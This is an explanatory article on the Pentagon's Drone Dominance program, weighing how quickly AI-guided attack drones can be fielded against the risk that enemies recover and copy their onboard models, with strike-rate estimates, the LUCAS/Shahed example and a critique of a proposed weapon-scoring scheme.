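In the public documents on Drone Dominance, "security" mostly means supply-chain security. The request for information asked for "low-cost, supply-chain secure" manufacturing, according to DefenseScoop. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, asked for low cost, large numbers and a resilient supply chain in its April 2026 call for the second phase. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* describes detailed rules on where components come from, under which a legal drone may still not qualify for future military orders. Such rules help keep hostile parts out of a drone, but they don't stop an enemy from reading what is stored on its computer.

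A slide from Carahsoft, a technology reseller, lists "strengthening cybersecurity measures" for the 2027 phase but doesn't specify them. They could just as easily concern radio links as stored models. The program may also have unpublished anti-tamper requirements, since the Pentagon usually doesn't disclose them. But the program's public emphasis suggests that manufacturers win orders on price, performance and delivery.

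### Speed against exposure

People who accept the risk of the enemy recovering a cheap drone's model think every part of the drone should be easy to replace. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made this case for Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field large numbers of autonomous systems. It wrote that attritable systems don't need long maintenance and let the military "move on to the next thing" when the enemy changes. On this view, an army that replaces its drones quickly enough doesn't need to worry much about what the enemy learns from old ones.

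Delaying AI drones to add protection can mean far fewer successful strikes. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, with 1,000 drones a month and the earlier assumptions about exposure, drones without AI score 150 hits a month, unprotected AI drones 638 and protected ones 713. If adding protection delays the AI by a month, the army loses 488 hits and then gains 75 a month, so it needs six and a half months to catch up. If successive models are similar, the gain is only 15 hits a month, and catching up takes two and a half years.

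Skilled pilots lose less from the wait, because they already succeed 30–50% of the time without AI, according to CSIS. A developer can also avoid much of the delay by choosing a module that supports encryption and shipping the first batch without it, but this is reasonable only if the developer switches encryption on in the next batch.

In Small Wars Journal, however, James Giordano and John Bitterman of the US National Defense University argue that a lost drone can expose its AI, sensors and mission data and make reverse engineering possible, which may matter far more than the price of a replacement. They also worry that commanders become used to losses and stop considering what each one reveals. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that Russia is studying the Ukrainian equipment it brings down.

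The US LUCAS drone shows that a cheap weapon can be worth copying. The US developed it from an Iranian Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces had reportedly recovered, according to FlightGlobal, and then fired it at Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said the Americans had taken the drones home, "made them better, and fired them right back". But the US copied the Shahed mainly for its airframe and low price, and its design stayed in service for years, whereas an onboard model that changes every two months is harder to exploit.

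Giordano and Bitterman propose scoring weapons from 1 to 7 on criteria that include capture risk and the sensitivity of what an enemy might learn. They want to combine the scores so that no single factor dominates, but this could hide a high capture risk for a model that thousands of drones share. They give the number of criteria as both ten and twelve. With twelve criteria of equal weight, moving capture risk from the best score to the worst would change the combined score by only half a point.

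Their warning is strongest when the same model also runs in more expensive weapons. If a company puts one recognition network into a $2,300 drone and a $100,000 munition, an enemy who extracts the network from the drone also has the munition's network. The company should then base its protection budget on everything that uses the network, including the munition.

General-purpose AI could widen this gap between a drone's price and the value of its software. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. It says the leading American AI companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones because an enemy could steal the weights. Models with public weights avoid that risk, but the best of them are Chinese, so the US military might have to choose between a Chinese model and a weaker American one.
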